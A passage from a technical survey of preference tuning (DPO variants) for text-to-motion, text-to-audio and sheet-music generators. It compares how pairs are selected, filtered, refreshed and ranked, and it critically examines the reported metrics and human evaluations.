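In the last row, the generator has become worse at denoising the preferred motion, but the loss is as low as in the row above. Fu and colleagues observed this when they tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. The errors on winners and losers both tended to rise during training while the gap between them widened, and image quality could deteriorate. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) illustrates a possible outcome with a toy experiment in which realistic data lie on a curved surface and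 tuning with DPO moves many samples off it. For motion, leaving the surface would mean poses or movements that no body makes.

Fu and colleagues prevent the rise by limiting the loser's influence on each update. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two errors, $\lambda$ the weight of the loser and $\eta$ the size of the step. One update changes the winner's error by approximately

$$-\eta\left(\lVert g_w\rVert^2-\lambda\,g_w\cdot g_l\right)$$

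If the product $g_w\cdot g_l$ is zero or negative, the winner's error does not rise for any $\lambda$. If it is positive, $\lambda$ must be at most $\lVert g_w\rVert^2/(g_w\cdot g_l)$. For example, if the loser's gradient points the same way as the winner's and is twice as long, the loser can have at most half its normal weight. Comparing full parameter gradients would take a lot of compute, so the method uses gradients with respect to the predicted noise and lowers the limit by a safety margin.

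Pairs of similar motions are probably most prone to this problem, because their gradients tend to point in similar directions. The random-halves rule produces more of these pairs than the extreme rule.

*MotionFlux* (2025), which presents a text-to-motion generator, uses a simpler remedy, adding the winner's error to the loss with a weight $\alpha$. At $\alpha=1$, the totals for the last two rows of the table would be 0.58 and 0.63, so training would favor the generator that improves on the winner. Pappa and colleagues used the loss without either remedy.

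### Results on HumanML3D

The table shows how tuning affected MLD. Variety is the multimodality metric, which measures how much the motions for one caption differ from each other. Higher values mean more varied motions.

| Labels | Choice of pairs | Top-3 R-Precision | FID | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | untuned MLD | 0.755 | 0.459 | 2.65 |
| TMR | extremes | 0.759 | 0.325 | 2.63 |
| TMR | halves | 0.758 | 0.303 | 2.66 |
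| TMR | halves, with MDM's motions added | 0.759 | 0.345 | 2.59 |
| Guo | extremes | 0.752 | 0.336 | 2.74 |
| Guo | halves | 0.753 | 0.281 | 2.74 |
| Guo | halves, recording wins 25% of the time | 0.745 | 0.261 | 2.83 |
| Guo | halves, recording wins 50% of the time | 0.745 | 0.273 | 2.83 |
| Guo | halves, with MDM's motions added | 0.761 | 0.335 | 2.61 |
| Guo | halves, ranking during training | 0.677 | 0.276 | 3.48 |
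| Guo | the same, recording wins 25% of the time | 0.714 | 0.293 | 3.18 |

With random draws from the halves, TMR labels reduce FID by 34% and Guo labels by 39%. R-Precision hardly changes, and variety stays the same or rises slightly, so the generator shows no sign of having collapsed onto a few motions.

Guo's encoders also compute these metrics, so using them to evaluate the Guo-labelled runs is circular. The improvement with TMR labels is somewhat better evidence, though TMR learned from the same captions and recordings.

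The two selection rules differ only in FID. Drawing at random from the halves instead of taking the extremes lowers it by a further 0.055 with Guo labels and 0.022 with TMR labels. Both differences exceed the printed error margins of 0.007 to 0.009, but those margins probably come from repeated evaluations of one tuned model. *Executing your Commands via Motion Diffusion in Latent Space* (2022), which introduced MLD, computed its intervals this way from 20 runs. Tuning again with a different random seed could change FID by more than these margins. The advantage of random draws is plausible because it appears with both rankers, but two comparisons are weak evidence for a general rule.

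Using recordings as winners lowers FID further, to 0.261, but also lowers R-Precision by 0.008. One would expect this trade-off if some of these pairs contradict the ranker. Raising the probability from 0.25 to 0.5 brings no further benefit.

Adding MDM's motions to the lists makes FID worse with either ranker. Pappa and colleagues had hoped that MLD would learn from another generator's approach. It possibly didn't because MDM follows captions less well than MLD, with a top-3 R-Precision of 0.703, so many of its motions probably end up as losers. MLD was unlikely to produce those motions anyway, so learning to avoid them changes little. The text metrics did not get worse, and R-Precision with Guo labels even rose slightly, to 0.761. Still, a developer tuning MLD can apparently skip the large amount of computation needed to generate motions with MDM.

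### Ranking during training

In the last two runs in the table, Pappa and colleagues created the pairs during training instead of preparing them in advance. The frozen reference model generated new candidates, the ranker sorted them, and the pair was drawn at random from the two halves. This was practical only because MLD generates quickly.

FID fell to 0.276, about as low as with prepared pairs. But top-3 R-Precision fell from 0.755 to 0.677, and variety rose sharply, probably in part because fewer motions followed the caption. FID doesn't measure how well motions match the text, so a developer who looked only at FID would have considered this run a success.

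Pappa and colleagues think the generator needs more training iterations on each pair before it learns to approach the winner and avoid the loser. Too little training cannot fully explain the decline, because it should leave the generator close to its starting point of 0.755, not well below it. The weakness that Fu and colleagues found in the loss could cause such a decline, but testing this would require the denoising errors on winners and losers, which MoDiPO does not report.

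Making the recording the preferred item a quarter of the time raised R-Precision back to 0.714. The same change had lowered R-Precision with prepared pairs, so recordings may be most useful when training is otherwise unstable.

### MDM and KIT-ML

MDM improved much less. On HumanML3D its FID fell from 0.501 to 0.451 with TMR labels and to 0.486 with Guo labels, while its R-Precision stayed between 0.703 and 0.706. The FID error margins are 0.031 to 0.037. If they are independent 95% intervals, a difference has to reach about 0.05 to be distinguishable from noise. Only the gain from TMR labels reaches that, and just barely. TMR's lead over Guo's encoders is within the noise, and Guo's encoders did better for MLD, so these experiments do not establish which ranker is better.

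Tuning only the last layers may explain part of MDM's small gain. Pappa and colleagues list this restriction as a limitation and propose trying LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the original weights.

The KIT-ML experiments used only Guo labels because of the format conflict with TMR. MLD's FID fell from 0.733 to 0.623 and MDM's from 0.496 to 0.450. Top-3 R-Precision again stayed almost the same, at 0.720 for MLD and 0.725 for MDM.

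Pappa and colleagues could not obtain the original MLD model for KIT-ML, so they trained their own. In the comparison that Tan and colleagues compiled, the original MLD has an FID of 0.404 on this dataset, far better than the retrained model even after tuning. The 15% improvement therefore starts from a weak baseline, and a better-trained model might gain less. On HumanML3D the two baselines have similar FIDs, but the original's top-3 R-Precision is 0.772, higher than that of any tuned version in the table.

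### The best and worst of eight

Pappa and colleagues also tested consistency, because a generator that produces one good motion and seven poor ones for each prompt is of little practical use. They generated eight motions for every test prompt, ranked them with Guo's encoders, and computed the metrics separately for the best motions and the worst. The tuned MLD in this test was trained on Guo labels.

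| Dataset and metric | Worst, untuned | Worst, tuned | Best, untuned | Best, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanML3D, FID | 0.997 | 0.789 | 0.286 | 0.185 |
| HumanML3D, top-3 R-Precision | 0.511 | 0.487 | 0.914 | 0.916 |
| KIT-ML, FID | 1.037 | 0.769 | 0.865 | 0.763 |
| KIT-ML, top-3 R-Precision | 0.619 | 0.615 | 0.799 | 0.802 |

The gap in FID between best and worst shrinks from 0.711 to 0.604 on HumanML3D, and from 0.172 to 0.006 on KIT-ML. Pappa and colleagues conclude that tuning makes motion quality more consistent.

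The result for text match is the opposite. On HumanML3D, the gap in R-Precision grows from 0.403 to 0.429, and the worst motions match their captions less well than before. On KIT-ML, the gap is unchanged within the margins of error. The near-zero FID gap on KIT-ML does not necessarily mean that the best and worst motions are equally good, because each selection covers only part of the generator's range. All the tuned generator's motions together have an FID of 0.623, better than that of either selection.

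When the untuned MLD generates eight motions per prompt and only the best is kept, the FID on HumanML3D is 0.286. The tuned generator matches this with a single motion per prompt, reaching 0.281. However, the best motions of the untuned MLD have an R-Precision of 0.914, while the tuned generator stays at 0.753. Some of that 0.914 is an artefact, since the same encoder selected and scored the motions, and real recordings reach only 0.797. Even so, the tuned generator shows almost none of the gain in text match that separated winners from losers.

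The results for multimodal distance support the same conclusion. Tuning MLD with the Guo labels, which were meant to reduce this distance, left it almost unchanged, at 3.294 compared with 3.292 before tuning. Tuning with TMR labels reduced it slightly, to 3.267.

The drop in FID has two possible explanations. Winners have a better FID than losers, so the generator may have learned what makes their movement more typical of the dataset without learning what ties it to the caption. Alternatively, further training on MLD's own motions may lower FID regardless of the labels. A run with winners and losers assigned at random would separate the two explanations, but MoDiPO's ablations do not include one.

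### What people would see

Pappa and colleagues' measurements show that tuning brings MLD's motions as a group closer to the recorded data under Guo's encoders, while their measured match with the captions barely changes. This is a narrower result than the paper's claim that tuning makes motions significantly more realistic, and it doesn't establish whether individual motions look better. Among the five sets of motions that Voas and colleagues had people rate, FID correlated only weakly with naturalness.

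There was no human study. Pappa and colleagues instead show, for each of six prompts, one motion from MLD before tuning and one after. For "A person walks forwards, sits", the tuned generator captures the sitting better. For a prompt about jogging around, the untuned figure jogs on the spot and the tuned one does not. But for "A person is jogging forward in a steady manner", the untuned figure walks forward, while the tuned one stays where it is. Pappa and colleagues suspect that tuning made the generator give too much weight to the word "steady". Six chosen examples cannot show how often tuning helps and how often it does this kind of damage, but both could be measured with a blind comparison of a few hundred pairs, with one motion from each version of the generator.

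## Filtering pairs and renewing them during training

MoDiPO selects pairs using only the ranking of the candidates. If all eight motions for a prompt score between 0.80 and 0.82, the best still becomes a winner and the worst a loser, and the DPO loss gives that pair as much weight as any other. The pairs also stay the same throughout tuning, while the generator changes. Developers have addressed the first problem by discarding unreliable pairs and the second by making new pairs during training.

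### Which pairs to discard

A small gap between two scores is weak evidence about which output people would prefer. CLAP scores correlate only weakly with listeners' ratings. Under the normal model used earlier, CLAP's label is right 52% of the time when two clips' scores differ by a quarter of a standard deviation, 59% when they differ by one standard deviation, and 74% when they differ by three.

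Training results support this. In *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025), the images for each prompt formed six possible pairs, and ImageReward scored each image. DPO improved the image generator fastest and most when it used only the pair with the largest score gap. Improvement was slow with the smallest-gap pair, and using all six pairs gave a result in between. *Finding the Sweet Spot* also reports poor results when language models are trained on pairs with small gaps, although no choice of pairs made a model worse than it was before tuning.

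The case against very large gaps is weaker. It usually rests on the gradient of the DPO loss, which gives each pair the weight $\sigma(-z)$, where $z$ is $\beta$ times the gap between the two log-ratios. The weight is 0.5 at $z=0$, 0.12 at $z=2$ and 0.007 at $z=5$. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) therefore selects pairs with a small $z$. But $z$ measures how far the generator separates the two outputs, not how far apart the ranker scored them. As *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) points out, the generator and the reference model are identical at the first update, so $z$ is zero and every pair starts with the same weight. A pair with an obviously bad loser probably loses influence sooner, because the generator quickly learns to avoid such outputs.

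As with the choice of losers, an upper limit may matter mainly when there are many candidates. *Finding the Sweet Spot* used 200 responses per prompt, and avoiding both extremes raised the win rate by about three percentage points.

A strict minimum gap also leaves fewer pairs to train on. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, raising the required gap from one point to five cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. Another option is to build the gap into the loss, so that a clear win counts for more than a narrow one. *HarmoniDPO* (2026) does this for a generator that adds sound to video.

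### Tango 2 and its thresholds

Tango 2 (2024) sets both minimum scores and limits on the gap. Majumder and colleagues started with captions from AudioCaps, a dataset of described sound recordings. They grouped the captions into 200 clusters by meaning and took 70 from each, for a total of 14,000. The generator Tango then produced the clips, and the losers came from three sources:

1. Other attempts at the same caption. Tango made four clips, either all with 50 denoising steps or with 5, 25, 50 and 100 steps, and the three with lower CLAP scores became losers.
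2. Captions with changed events. GPT-4 turned "People cheering and race cars racing by" into, for example, "Crowd applauding and bicycles speeding past". The clip for the original caption was the winner, and the clip for the altered caption was the loser.
3. Captions with a changed sequence. For captions with words such as "before" or "then", GPT-4 reordered, added or removed events. A man who spoke before a sewing machine started would now speak after it.

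The tuned generator receives only the original caption, so a loser from the second or third source is a plausible clip that matches a slightly different caption. The label comes from how the clips were made. Majumder and colleagues used CLAP only to check it, dropping any pair whose loser had the higher CLAP score.

They then scored the remaining pairs with two checkpoints of LAION's CLAP, called A and B here. A pair had to meet every condition under both checkpoints.

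| Condition | CLAP A | CLAP B |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's score | at least 0.45 | at least 0.60 |
| Loser's score | at least 0.40 | at least 0 |
| Gap | 0.05 to 0.35 | 0.08 to 0.70 |

The table below shows how the filter would treat three invented pairs for the caption "a dog barks, then a car drives away". Each cell gives the winner's score, then the loser's.

| Loser | CLAP A | CLAP B | Result |
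|---|---|---|---|
| has no car | 0.58, 0.46 | 0.66, 0.41 | kept |
| has the car first, then the dog | 0.55, 0.49 | 0.64, 0.59 | dropped, because the gap under B is only 0.05 |
| is mostly static | 0.56, 0.12 | 0.67, 0.05 | dropped, because under A the loser scores below 0.40 and the gap exceeds 0.35 |

The second pair is the only one that could teach the generator the order of events. CLAP is poor at detecting order, so the filter probably removes many pairs that differ only in order and keeps reordered pairs that also differ in some other way. *Crossfeed* (2026), which also makes losers from altered instructions, avoids this by not requiring a minimum gap for them.

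The upper limits on the gap exclude few pairs. Under A the loser must score at least 0.40, so a gap above 0.35 is possible only if the winner scores above 0.75. The minimum scores matter more and also change the mix of prompts. If every clip for a difficult caption gets a low CLAP score, that caption contributes no pairs, even though the generator may need the most improvement on it.

The filter left 15,025 pairs, which form the Audio-Alpaca dataset. Of these, 5,729 came from repeated attempts, 4,544 from changed events and 4,752 from changed sequences. Majumder and colleagues trained Tango for one epoch on only the winners and then for four epochs with DPO, which took about three and a half hours on two GPUs.

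| | Tango | Tango 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CLAP score | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Relevance, rated by people | 3.77 | 4.07 |
| Quality, rated by people | 3.81 | 3.99 |
| Fréchet Audio Distance (lower is better) | 2.51 | 2.69 |

The human ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, come from a listening test with 50 prompts and at least four raters per clip. If the difference between the two generators varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of one point, the margin of error is 0.28. Only the gain in relevance exceeds that margin, and it does so narrowly.

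Fréchet Audio Distance, the audio counterpart of FID, got worse overall. It rose from 2.55 to 3.29 for captions that describe a sequence and fell from 3.04 to 2.84 for the others. Listeners still rated Tango 2's clips for the sequence captions as more relevant than Tango's, at 3.99 against 3.67.

Majumder and colleagues also trained versions without some of the pairs. When they used only the pairs from repeated attempts, the CLAP score stayed at 0.54, so the altered captions account for the measured gain. Yet the generator learned little about order from the reordered captions. On a separate test, Tango put 88.2% of event pairs in the wrong order, and Tango 2 put 87.0% in the wrong order.

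### New pairs in every round

Fixed pairs become outdated because they show mistakes the generator made before tuning. If the generator learns to stop leaving out the car, for example, the old pairs still penalise that error and contain no examples of any new faults. Some of the old winners may also be worse than the generator's typical new clips.

Hung, Majumder and colleagues (2024), in *TANGOFLUX*, therefore replace the pairs in every round of training. One round has four steps:

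1. Draw 20,000 captions at random from the 45,000 in the AudioCaps training set.
2. Generate five clips for each caption with the current generator.
3. Rank the clips with CLAP and pair the best with the worst. There is no minimum score or gap.
4. Train for eight epochs on the 20,000 pairs, and use the resulting generator in the next round.

Hung and colleagues trained TangoFlux for five rounds with new pairs each round, and compared this with five rounds on the first set of pairs. With the fixed pairs, the CLAP score peaked in the second round and ended lower than after the first. With new pairs, it rose until the fourth round. Renewal does not always help, since in MoDiPO, ranking during training weakened the match with the captions. One difference is that TangoFlux trains for eight epochs on each set before replacing it.

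TangoFlux also adds a loss on the winners, the remedy that MotionFlux later adopted. The generator uses flow matching, in which a network learns the velocity that carries random noise $x_0$ along a straight line to a clip $x_1$:

$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_1+t\,x_0,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FM}}=\lVert u_\theta(x_t,t)-(x_0-x_1)\rVert^2$$

Here $t$ is the share of noise in the mixture and $u_\theta$ is the network's prediction. The DPO part of the loss compares these velocity errors in the same way that Diffusion-DPO compares noise errors, and the full loss is

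$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CRPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FM}}(x_w)$$

The second term should keep the error on the winner from rising. In the experiment with fixed pairs, the errors on winners and losers still rose in every round, but more slowly than with DPO alone. The CLAP score was higher with the added term, and the other metrics were about the same.

Before relying on a ranker for training, a developer can test it with best-of-N selection, which means generating N outputs and keeping the one with the highest score. For the tuned TangoFlux, selecting from 15 clips instead of generating just one raised the CLAP score from 0.480 to 0.502. This increase is unsurprising because CLAP also chose the clips, although Hung and colleagues used a different checkpoint for the evaluation. Better evidence comes from the sound labels that a separate audio tagger gave each clip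 and the corresponding real recording. The divergence between these labels fell from 1.15 to 1.11, with a low of 1.08 at ten clips. Fréchet distance didn't change.

Hung and colleagues also compared one round of their own pairs with two fixed datasets, Audio-Alpaca and BATON. For BATON, they paired clips that people had accepted with rejected ones for the same caption.

| Pairs used for tuning | CLAP score | Label divergence | Fréchet distance |
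|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.431 | 1.22 | 80.2 |
| BATON | 0.437 | 1.20 | 80.5 |
| Audio-Alpaca | 0.448 | 1.20 | 80.0 |
| CLAP-ranked, from TangoFlux itself | 0.453 | 1.18 | 79.1 |

The lead over Audio-Alpaca is small, and CLAP scores favour datasets that CLAP labelled. Further training rounds helped more than the choice of dataset, since the finished generator reaches a CLAP score of 0.480.

People rated the finished TangoFlux higher than Tango 2 and two other generators for both relevance and quality, using 50 prompts that each described three to six events. The test didn't include the untuned TangoFlux, so it doesn't show how much the preference pairs contributed.

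*Improving Text-to-Audio Instruction Following* (Kuan, Kim et al., 2026) makes that comparison for a single round. It also replaces the score threshold with two requirements, that a clip contain every sound in the caption and that the sounds be in the right order. An audio language model checks each clip against them. A winner must meet both requirements, and a loser must fail at least one. The table gives the percentage of generated clips that meet both.

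| Pairs used for tuning | Two events | Three events | Four events |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 72.0 | 32.8 | 7.6 |
| BATON | 72.7 | 34.5 | 8.3 |
| CLAP's best against its worst | 76.7 | 37.3 | 10.2 |
| Audio-Alpaca | 78.5 | 40.9 | 11.7 |
| Explicit requirements | 85.5 | 55.0 | 18.4 |

Audio-Alpaca works better here than freshly ranked clips, even though it was made with an older generator. This is probably because its altered captions produce losing clips with missing or misplaced sounds, whether or not CLAP would have detected those errors.

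These percentages may exaggerate the last row's lead, because a larger version of the judge that labelled the pairs computed them. Listeners' ratings still support that lead, with average relevance at 3.39 before tuning, 3.55 with CLAP's pairs and 4.28 with the explicit requirements. Quality ratings barely changed, at 3.38, 3.32 and 3.39.

Developers still use CLAP's ranking. *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (2026) uses it to choose winners and losers, even though its system also includes a ranker trained on human votes.

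### The same recipe for motion

MotionFlux applies the TangoFlux procedure to motion with few changes. It replaces CLAP as the ranker with TMR++, the version of TMR that Bensabath and colleagues trained on several datasets. Each round again generates new candidates for randomly drawn captions, pairs the best with the worst and trains for eight epochs. The developers stopped after three rounds because the results no longer improved.

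Training on fixed pairs failed in the same way as in audio. In a four-round comparison, the TMR++ score with fixed pairs began to fall by the second round and FID rose sharply. Both measures kept improving when training used new pairs.

The overall gain from tuning is small. *MotionFlux* reports that top-1 R-Precision rose from 0.530 to 0.536 over the preference rounds, while FID fell from 0.086 to 0.078. The untuned generator's FID was already far below MLD's 0.473, so most of the advantage over MLD comes from the generator's design and ordinary training.

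Even these figures are uncertain, because the main comparison may include selection by TMR++. In the paper's best-of-N test, the FID is 0.102 with a single motion per prompt and 0.086 with the best of ten. The untuned generator's entry in the main comparison matches the best-of-ten row in both FID and diversity. The paper also reports no human ratings, so it is unclear whether people would notice the improvement.

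### Three rounds of sheet music

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a similar procedure with listeners in *NotaGen*. Their generator writes classical sheet music for prompts that name a period, a composer and a type of ensemble, such as Baroque, Bach and keyboard. There is no caption to compare with, so CLaMP 2 scores each piece by the cosine similarity between its embedding and the average embedding of the real pieces for that prompt. An average over few pieces is unreliable, so Wang and colleagues used only the 112 prompts with more than ten real pieces.

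In each of three rounds, the generator produced about 100 pieces per prompt. Wang and colleagues randomly paired winners from the top 10% by score with losers from the bottom 10%. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the average gap between winners and losers is about 3.5 standard deviations, compared with 2.3 for the best and worst of five in TangoFlux. A percentage cutoff also adapts to each prompt, so difficult prompts still contribute pairs, whereas Tango 2's fixed minimum might exclude them. Wang and colleagues also barred a piece from winning if it did not group the staves of the same instrument together.

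With plain DPO, the winners became less probable and the music got worse. Wang and colleagues therefore added a penalty inside the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_w)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_w)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_l)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_l)}-\beta\lambda\max\!\Big(0,\log\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_w)}{p_\theta(x_w)}\Big)\right)$$

The penalty is zero as long as the winner is at least as probable as it was under the reference model. Suppose the winner becomes half as probable and the loser an eighth as probable. With the paper's settings of $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda=10$, plain DPO rewards this change because its loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63, but with the penalty the loss rises to 1.01.

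The researchers applied the method to NotaGen and to MuPT, an existing sheet music generator. Bar errors are the percentage of bars in which the notes of different parts don't add up to the same length.

| Rounds | NotaGen, CLaMP 2 score | NotaGen, bar errors | MuPT, CLaMP 2 score | MuPT, bar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.570 | 0.27% | 0.515 | 0.82% |
| 1 | 0.674 | 0.18% | 0.596 | 1.52% |
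| 2 | 0.708 | 0.16% | 0.631 | 2.60% |
| 3 | 0.730 | 0.18% | 0.674 | 4.68% |

NotaGen's score rose in every round, most in the first and least in the third. MuPT's score also rose in every round, but its bar errors increased almost sixfold. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause is MuPT's tokenization, which can merge a note's length and pitch into one token. A rule against choosing pieces with bar errors as the preferred piece in a pair might have limited the increase.

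In the listening tests, 92 participants from music colleges compared pairs of pieces written for the same prompt, with at least 35 valid responses per test. NotaGen, MuPT and a third generator, which writes MIDI, all received more votes after three rounds of tuning than before. This is good evidence that the ranker's preferences helped, even for MuPT. But participants heard only the versions from before the first round and after the last, so the tests can't show whether one or two rounds would have been better.

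### Recorded winners and fresh losers

SoPo (Tan et al., NeurIPS 2025) renews only the losing sample in each pair. Tan and colleagues based this choice on an analysis of what DPO learns from fixed pairs and from pairs generated during training.

With fixed pairs, the gradient of the DPO loss equals the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathrm{gt}}\Vert p_\theta)$, where $p_{\mathrm{gt}}$ is the distribution over rankings in the data and $p_\theta$ is the one implied by the generator's log-ratios. Each caption usually has only one labelled ranking, so $p_{\mathrm{gt}}$ gives that ranking a probability of 100% and the divergence reduces to $-\log p_\theta$ of that ranking. This value keeps falling as the gap between the winner's and loser's log-ratios widens. The generator therefore learns to avoid a few losers very strongly, but may continue to make other common mistakes that the dataset doesn't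 contain.

Fresh pairs have a different bias because the generator supplies its own training examples, so each motion influences training in proportion to how often the generator produces it. If an excellent motion has a probability of one in a thousand, it appears in only 0.4% of groups of four candidates. Some motions also lose when candidates are ranked within a group, even if all are good.

Tan and colleagues argue that MoDiPO has both problems, because its winners come from a generator and its pairs are fixed. Their formula for MoDiPO describes only the version that pairs the best motion with the worst. Drawing pairs at random from the two halves reduces the repetition, and using recordings as some of the winners adds motions that the generator might rarely produce.

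In SoPo, the winner is always the caption's real recording. For the loser, the current generator makes two motions (for MLD) or four (for MDM), and TMR scores them. The lowest-scoring motion becomes the loser if its score is below a threshold $\tau$ of 0.45. Otherwise there is no loser, and the generator trains on the recording alone.

If four candidate motions for the prompt "a person walks forward, then sits" scored 0.71, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.39, the last would be used as the loser. If they scored 0.84, 0.81, 0.79 and 0.74 instead, none of them would be.

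Let $d(x)$ be the tuned generator's denoising error on a motion minus the reference model's. Leaving out constants for the noise level, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\begin{cases}-\log\sigma\big(-\beta_w\,d(x_w)+\beta\,d(x_l)\big)&\text{if the loser scores below }\tau\\[2pt]-\log\sigma\big(-\beta_w\,d(x_w)\big)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the weight $\beta_w=\beta(2-S)$, $S$ is the cosine similarity between the recording and the generated motion least like it. At $\beta=1$, the weight is 1.1 for a similarity of 0.9 and 1.8 for a similarity of 0.2, so recordings that differ more from the generator's output have more influence.

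The table compares the results for MLD on HumanML3D.

| Method | Top-1 R-Precision | Multimodal distance | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| untuned MLD | 0.453 | 3.292 | 0.459 |
| MoDiPO, TMR labels | 0.455 | 3.267 | 0.303 |
| MoDiPO, Guo labels | 0.452 | 3.294 | 0.281 |
| SoPo | 0.463 | 3.185 | 0.374 |

SoPo improves the match with the text more than MoDiPO does, but improves FID less. The difference between SoPo and the first version of MoDiPO can't be due to the ranker, since both use TMR. Tan and colleagues estimate that SoPo takes about a tenth as long as MoDiPO to generate training motions.

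The threshold involves a similar trade-off. When Tan and colleagues tuned a fast version of MDM, raising $\tau$ above 0.45 lowered top-1 R-Precision from 0.479 to as little as 0.466 but improved FID from 0.480 to as low as 0.430. They attribute this to more varied but less reliable losers.

A further experiment used a stronger reproduction of MLD to compare the sources of pairs directly.

| Pairs | Multimodal distance | FID |
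|---|---|---|
| untuned | 3.052 | 0.450 |
| fixed | 3.080 | 0.470 |
| fresh | 3.010 | 0.410 |
| simple combination of both | 2.985 | 0.340 |
| SoPo | 2.939 | 0.174 |

Fixed pairs made this generator slightly worse, whereas MoDiPO's fixed pairs reduced MLD's FID by a third or more, so the result may depend on how one builds the pairs. SoPo's winners are recordings from the dataset that defines the metrics, so some of its gain may come from further training on that data rather than from the preferences. Training on the recordings alone for the same number of steps would help separate the two effects. The tuned generator's top-1 R-Precision, 0.528, is also higher than that of real recordings, as with EasyTune, so it probably overstates how well the output matches the captions.

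Some human evidence supports SoPo. Annotators checked 500 generated motions for 100 prompts that mention directions such as left and right. Tan and colleagues report that tuning helped the generator follow these directions. TMR can supply some of the signal about direction, because it usually distinguishes left from right in HumanML3D captions.

### When to refresh and when to stop

A developer can start with one set of pairs and renew it after about eight epochs, the interval used in both TangoFlux and MotionFlux, where fixed pairs stopped helping by the second round. To check whether the pairs are out of date, the developer can score a few hundred new outputs and compare the scores with those of the stored pairs. If the stored losers average 0.45, for example, and new outputs rarely score below 0.55, the losers no longer represent the generator's mistakes. If new outputs score higher on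 average than the stored winners, the old pairs may even be limiting the generator's improvement.

The generator's speed limits how often renewal is practical. A round like TangoFlux's needs 100,000 outputs. MotionFlux takes 5 milliseconds per motion, so it could generate that many one at a time in about eight minutes. The original MDM takes about 25 seconds per motion and would need 29 days. Batching and additional GPUs shorten both times. Still, SoPo's approach is more realistic for a slow generator, because it needs only two to four new motions per caption and no new winners.

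Renewal usually replaces the reference model too. NotaGen, for example, uses the generator from the end of each round as the reference for the next. This loosens the limit on how far the generator can move. If every round reached the optimum of the DPO objective with the same reward $r$, the distribution after $k$ rounds would be

$$p_k(x\mid c)\;\propto\;p_0(x\mid c)\,\exp\!\big(k\,r(x,c)/\beta\big)$$

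where $p_0$ is the untuned generator. Five rounds at $\beta=0.1$ would then have the same effect as one round at $\beta=0.02$. Among the four candidates from the beginning, the motion with sliding feet would have a share of 48% after one round, 81% after five and 95% after ten. Real training stops short of the optimum, so the drift is slower, but each round still amplifies the ranker's errors along with its good judgements. A developer who wants more rounds can raise $\beta$ or keep the original reference model.

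A rising score from the ranker is not a reason to continue training, as MuPT's bar errors show. Even new human labels don't guarantee progress. *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (2025) tuned a speech generator with 200 new human-labelled pairs per round. Its Elo rating, based on listeners' choices between systems, rose from 1,097 after the first round to 1,190 after the second, then fell to 1,064 after the third. The share of wrongly transcribed characters kept falling, from 5.8% to 3.6% and then 3.3%. A developer who tracked only transcription errors would have kept the third version, which listeners liked less than the second.

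It is therefore safer to save the generator after every round and compare it with the previous version on prompts outside the training set. The comparison should include a blind test with people and at least one measure of faults that the ranker doesn't detect, such as sliding feet. If people no longer prefer the new version, or the faults increase noticeably, the developer should go back to the previous version and stop training.

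## Combining rankers and deciding when to pay for human labels

TMR can identify whether a figure sits down but hardly detects sliding feet. A movement scorer such as MotionCritic penalises the sliding but does not use the prompt. Combining the two could catch both sliding feet and mismatches with the prompt, but their scores are on different scales, and the method of combining them can change which pairs are used to train the generator.

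### One prompt, two rankers

The table returns to candidates A to D for "a person walks forward, then sits" and adds an invented movement score from a scorer trained on human choices. The score is highest for D, which walks smoothly but never sits, and lowest for B, whose feet slide.

| Candidate | Text similarity | Movement score | Average of normalised scores | Average win rate | Comparisons won |
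|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.78 | 0.1 | 0.42 | 61% | 4 of 6 |
| B | 0.81 | −0.8 | −0.27 | 52% | 3 of 6 |
| C | 0.70 | −0.1 | −0.01 | 48% | 2 of 6 |
| D | 0.42 | 0.8 | −0.13 | 39% | 3 of 6 |

Adding the raw scores would rank D first and B last, because the movement scores cover a range four times as wide as the similarity scores. To prevent this, a developer can normalise each ranker's scores by subtracting their mean over the four candidates and dividing by their standard deviation. Averaging the normalised scores ranks A first and B last.

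Another option is to average predicted win rates. Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, calculate how likely each output is to beat the $N-1$ others for the same prompt:

$$R_i=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

They do this for each ranker and average the results. In the example, this makes D the loser instead of B. Normalising gives both rankers the same spread, even if one barely separates the candidates, whereas win rates preserve the difference. The movement scorer gives D an 83% chance of beating B, while the text ranker gives B a 98% chance of beating D.

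Win rates need scores on a suitable scale. A scorer trained with the Bradley-Terry loss already has one, but a cosine similarity does not, so the example divides it by 0.1 first. Without this step, all the text win rates would be close to 50% and the movement scores would almost entirely determine the result. Lee and colleagues had the same problem with VQAScore, the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether an image shows the prompt. They set the chance that one image beats another to its share of the two images' combined score, so an image scoring 0.9 beats one scoring 0.6 only 60% of the time.

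Counting wins avoids the question of scale. A wins four of its six comparisons and C only two, so C becomes the loser. Requiring both rankers to agree gives the same pair, because A over C is the only one of the six pairs they order the same way. A stricter rule requires the winner to lead by some margin on every axis. If the required margin in similarity is 0.1, this prompt yields no pair, since A leads C by only 0.08.

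Every rule that yields a pair, except the raw sum, picks A, as the human viewer did. But what the generator learns depends on which sample is rejected. Preferring A over B trains it not to slide the feet, A over D trains it to include the sitting, and A over C trains it to follow the order of events.

### Independent and shared errors

Averaging helps most when the rankers make different mistakes. Suppose $k$ rankers are equally accurate, each has errors with variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the average error is

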